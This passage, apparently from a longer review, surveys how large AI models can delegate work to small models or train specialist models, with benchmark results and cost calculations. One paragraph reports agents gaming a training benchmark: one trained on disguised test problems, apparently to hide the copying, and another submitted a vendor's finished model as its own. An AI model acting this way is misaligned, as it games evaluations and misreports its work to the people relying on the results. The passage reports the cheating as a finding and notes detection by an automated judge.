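A company can have a large model lead a task and pass the easier parts to a small one. If the same job keeps coming up, the large model might also train a small model to specialize in it. Either arrangement could keep much of the savings from using small models without relying on them alone to handle unforeseen tasks.

### How Delegent divides the work

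*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested delegation with a harness built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code runs a main loop that can start subagents, which are separate agent loops that each start with an empty context. Delegent sends every call from the main loop to a large model and every call from a subagent to a small or mid-sized one. The harness needs no training, so a user can swap either model.

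Suppose the task is to add a feature to a programming language's interpreter. The large model writes a short brief asking a subagent to find the code that loads modules, name the files to change and list the relevant tests. The subagent searches the code, reads the files and returns a report of at most 150 words. Only the report enters the large model's context. This saves money because an agent re-reads its whole context at every step, so it keeps paying for a long file after opening it. (Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and the cost figures below include that discount.)

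For search tasks, the subagent returns an answer with quoted evidence, its sources and its confidence. The harness checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document. The large model always writes the final answer or makes the main code changes itself.

The large model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The helpers were Qwen3.8-27B, which needs a workstation graphics card at the 8-bit precision used here, and MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. The table gives the number of tasks solved and the large model's cost per task.

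| Tasks | Large model alone | With 27B helper | With 2B helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 short coding tasks) | 46, $0.24 | 46, $0.11 | 47, $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 longer ones) | 63, $0.62 | 63, $0.23 | 62, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE (50 very long ones) | 29, $2.11 | 29, $0.70 | 30, $0.71 |
| Search questions (694) | 663, $0.091 | 663, $0.037 | – |

The 27B helper cut the large model's cost by 67% on DeepSWE and 59% on search. The 2B helper cut it by 66% on DeepSWE. Paying a provider to run the 27B model would add about ten cents per DeepSWE task, bringing the total to 38% of the original cost. Each coding set is small, but the three systems solved 138, 138 and 139 of the 175 coding tasks overall, so a large undetected drop in performance is unlikely.

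The saving depends on how much routine work the large model can hand over. On tasks where it would make fewer than 25 calls alone, delegation reduced the cost only to about 60% of what it would be without delegation, and 11% of these tasks became more expensive. On tasks of over 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. Delegation saved only 31% for Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, because that model plans before acting and takes 18 turns per task on its own, compared with 84 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Delegating to the 27B helper also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

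### Why the large model kept the main coding

Gu and Lin had each helper model attempt 30 DeepSWE tasks on its own. The 27B model solved five and the 2B model solved none. The two did nearly equally well as helpers because that work was much easier. For each DeepSWE task, the 27B helpers made about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files, ran the tests 12 times and wrote a few throwaway scripts.

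This division of labour came from a written instruction for the large model to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, and check any reported fact before basing a fix on it. Gu and Lin ran DeepSWE with and without the instruction. Costs are relative to the large model working with its own subagents and no instruction.

| Model running the subagents | Without instruction | With instruction |
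|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 solved, 100% | 34 solved, 60% |
| 27B | 28 solved, 55% | 29 solved, 33% |
| 2B | 22 solved, 51% | 30 solved, 34% |

Without the instruction, the system with the 2B helper solved seven fewer tasks than the large model alone. With 50 tasks, part of that gap could be chance, but the large model may also have sometimes given the helper coding it couldn't do. The instruction also banned task lists and limited the length of reports, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the coding with the large model.

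The instruction saved 40% even when the large model ran its own subagents, and replacing those subagents with a 27B model saved another 27 percentage points. Less than half of the total saving therefore comes from using a smaller model.

Delegent avoids the problem of unforeseen tasks by giving the helper familiar work. A repository may be new to the 2B model, but the model has probably practised searching code and running tests many times. This supports NVIDIA's point that agents can break complex jobs into simple pieces, though here a large model divides the work. An article republished by O'Reilly describes a similar case, in which a trained helper, Terminus-4B, runs terminal commands for larger models.

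### Training a specialist on demand

Delegation still uses the large model on every task. A more ambitious reply to the case for large models is that they are needed only while a task is new. An agent running on a large model could gather examples of the task, train a small model on them and hand the task over. The small model would then be trained for a task that no human developer had foreseen.

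For this to work, the large model has to be good at building specialists as well as at the task itself. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can build them. They gave each agent a base model (one that has only been pre-trained), a target test, internet access and ten hours on one data-centre graphics card. The agent had to find data, write the training code and return a better model, without training on the test's questions or substituting another model. They used four base models of 1.7B to 4B parameters and seven tests.

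The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions of the same models scored 51.1%. Much of the improvement probably came from teaching the models to format their answers, since the base models scored 18.1% without any training when the prompt included a few examples.

Function calling was far easier to teach. On simple single calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent could spend all ten hours on this one skill, while Google had to train its model for general use.

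Newer agents do better. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported these scores for general coding agents that trained one of the base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Who trained the model | Average of all seven tests | Function calling | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | – | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 18.9 | 28.5 |
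| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Alibaba | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 26.7 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's finished one, and beat Alibaba's model on function calling. But the agents are inconsistent. Kimi K3 did well on school mathematics but made no progress on function calling. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improve results by giving the agent a more structured way to search for data, train and test. It also proposes generating many such training jobs so that models can learn to do them.

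Agents sometimes cheated. In one batch of runs, an automated judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. Opus 4.6 once copied test problems and changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model after its own attempts failed. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. A company that lets an agent build a specialist model for a private task would need its own hidden test, or it could deploy a model that has only memorised the examples.

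### Millions of items and a small budget

PostTrainBench uses known tests with known answers, which a new task may lack. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items without the answers. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics card and five million tokens, weighted by type, to label them all. Its own model couldn't process every item within those limits, so the agent had to build something that needed less compute, such as a small model or an ordinary program.

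There were three tasks: extracting a stated attribute from a product listing, judging how well a product matches a shopper's search, and detecting text written by AI. If $N$ is the number of items and $\bar c$ the average cost of asking the large model about one, the two approaches cost

$$C_{\mathrm{direct}}\approx N\bar c,\qquad C_{\mathrm{built}}=C_{\mathrm{build}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_{\mathrm{run}}(x_i),$$

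where $c_{\mathrm{run}}(x_i)$ is what the finished system spends on calls to the large model for item $x_i$. This was nearly always zero, because the agents usually built systems that worked without the large model.

In the best cases, having a large model build a system cost far less than having it answer every item directly. For product attributes, systems built by Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.461 on F1, compared with 0.483 when the model answered a sample of items directly. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts both wrong and missing answers. Building and running a system cost about $31, while answering every item directly would have cost about $27,900. For shopping searches, the systems scored 82% as high as direct answering, at about 1/657 of the cost.

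Most attempts did much worse. Of 60 runs by ten models, 48 scored lower than the same model did when it performed the task directly, by more than the margin of error. Sonthalia and colleagues also tried a fixed recipe with the same token budget, in which a cheap model, GLM 5.3 Flash, labeled random items until the tokens ran out. They then fine-tuned two students, of 0.6B and 360M parameters, on those labels. The better student beat 31 of the 60 agent runs. A company may therefore do better with a plain distillation script than by letting an agent choose the method.

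Many runs failed because of poor project management. Eight used up their tokens without delivering a complete set of answers. Four of those eight were by GPT-5.6 Sol, the best builder in the *TrainExplorer* comparison, although the harness and limits were different there. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened the file, was shown only 49 lines, and answered only those 49 items out of millions. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the runs that had hit the token limit and let them continue past it, Opus 5's average score on AI detection rose from 0.713 to 0.929, above its direct score. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell short.

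In all three tasks, the finished system answers one fixed question about every item, and it doesn't need long plans or tools. PostTrainBench's function-calling test is a little closer to an agent's work, but it covers only single calls. There is therefore good evidence that large models can build specialists for narrow, repetitive questions, but almost none that they can build small agents to carry out a company's many-step workflow.

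### Moving an existing agent's calls to small models

A company that already runs an agent on a large model has a simpler source of training data. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* proposes a procedure with six steps:

1. Log every call the agent makes to the model, except those in direct conversation with a person. Keep the prompts, the outputs and the contents of tool calls.
2. Collect enough data, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb, and remove personal and confidential details.
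3. Cluster similar prompts and actions to find the tasks that recur, such as extracting data from one kind of document.
4. Choose candidate small models for each task by their abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune them on that task's examples, in some cases by distilling the large model's outputs.
6. Retrain the specialists, and the router that assigns calls to models, as new data come in.

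The paper doesn't test the procedure. It estimates that specialists could take over about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These figures are judgements about what each agent does, not experimental results. The fifth step can also pass on a teacher's shortcuts, just as copying trajectories taught small models to skip searches.

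*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) tested something like the last two steps, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carrying them out. The system receives a deployed small model's mistakes, groups them by cause and writes corrected examples. It adds similar inputs that need a different answer, so that the model doesn't apply the correction too widely, and mixes in 10% to 20% of old training data to limit forgetting. It accepts a retrained model only if at most two previously correct answers on a separate test set have become wrong.

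With these precautions, the system maintained or improved performance in all seven scenarios on a benchmark of synthetic logs, while simple retraining lowered it by as much as 43 points. In a test that imitated a real deployment, accuracy at identifying what a user wanted rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. These too are mostly narrow tasks such as classification.

The procedure also needs a heavily used agent. If a task comes up 20 times a day, collecting 10,000 examples from the logs takes 500 days, unless the large model generates some of them.

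### When a specialist pays for itself

An illustrative calculation shows when building a specialist makes sense. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a company wants a small model to handle bookings in its private room system. Building the specialist costs $B$, which includes examples, training, testing and staff time. A booking costs $c_L$ with the large model and $c_S$ with the specialist. The specialist hands a share $f$ of bookings back to the large model, which starts again. The number of bookings needed to recover the cost is

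$$n^*=\frac{B}{c_L-c_S-f\,c_L}.$$

With $B=\$2{,}000$, $c_L=10$ cents, $c_S=1$ cent and $f=10\%$, each booking saves 8 cents, so the company breaks even after 25,000 bookings, or 50 days at 500 bookings a day. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saving per day | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $40 | 50 |
| Specialist hands back half of the bookings | $20 | 100 |
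| Delegation to an untrained helper has already cut $c_L$ to 4 cents | $13 | 154 |
| Only 50 bookings a day | $4 | 500 |

Delegation weakens the case for training a specialist, because it captures much of the saving with no training cost.

Now suppose the booking system changes on day 30 and the specialist stops working. By then it has saved $1,200, so the company has lost $800. If reusing the old examples and tests cuts the cost of a rebuild to $500, and the rebuild is immediate, the company breaks even around day 63. If the system changes every 30 days, the company still breaks even on day 75. But if each rebuild costs $2,000, the company loses another $800 every 30 days and never recovers the money.

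A change that nobody notices is worse, because the specialist may keep applying the old rule, as the fine-tuned 7B model did when a tool's discount changed. If a wrong booking costs $2 to fix, one undetected error in every 25 bookings cancels the saving.

Break-even points vary widely in practice. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a small local model that extracts findings from radiology reports. Labelling 2,000 reports and running the final training cost about $6 in computing, and processing each report then cost about a fifteenth as much as with GPT-4o at its standard price. The savings would repay the $6 after about 2,700 reports, but that figure excludes the experiments needed to work out how to train the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a local specialist with Jev, a commercial model for quick decisions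 that charges 1.6 cents per thousand decisions. Price barely affects the choice between them until the volume reaches tens of millions of decisions.

Such calculations usually assume that the task stays the same. *TRACER* (2026) finds that a $2,800 training run to reduce the text an agent keeps in its context would pay for itself in 24 days at 1,000 sessions a day. It notes that this estimate excludes maintenance and changes in the tasks, among other costs.

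### What still falls to the large model

Someone has to notice when a specialist goes out of date. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a deployed system that handles this for ordinary programs, which it writes instead of training small models. One agent wrote a library of 44 programs once, using 800,000 tokens, and another reviews their logs for signs that the data or environment have changed. To fix a flagged program, the system first generates and tests a new version, which a person reviews before it goes into use. When a field in the live data had a different type from the one in testing, a program stopped with a reproducible error. Code that a model wrote afresh for each request had silently adapted, which hid the inconsistency.

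The large model also has to do the new task until a specialist is ready, and then handle the cases the specialist can't. In its three examples, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* leaves much the same work to large models, at least at first: planning that has to adapt, debugging, and dealing with programs that behave unexpectedly. *Agentic Routing* (2026) proposes continually training specialists on an agent's logs, but it keeps large general models in the pool and has a router choose which model to use.

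At the start of a project, the company may not yet know what the task is. The O'Reilly article credits Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla with the point that a large general model makes most sense at this stage, because a team can learn what it needs by experimenting with the model. If someone needs an unusual job done only once, there are no later calls over which to recover the cost of a specialist model, so the large model has to do the job itself or direct helpers.
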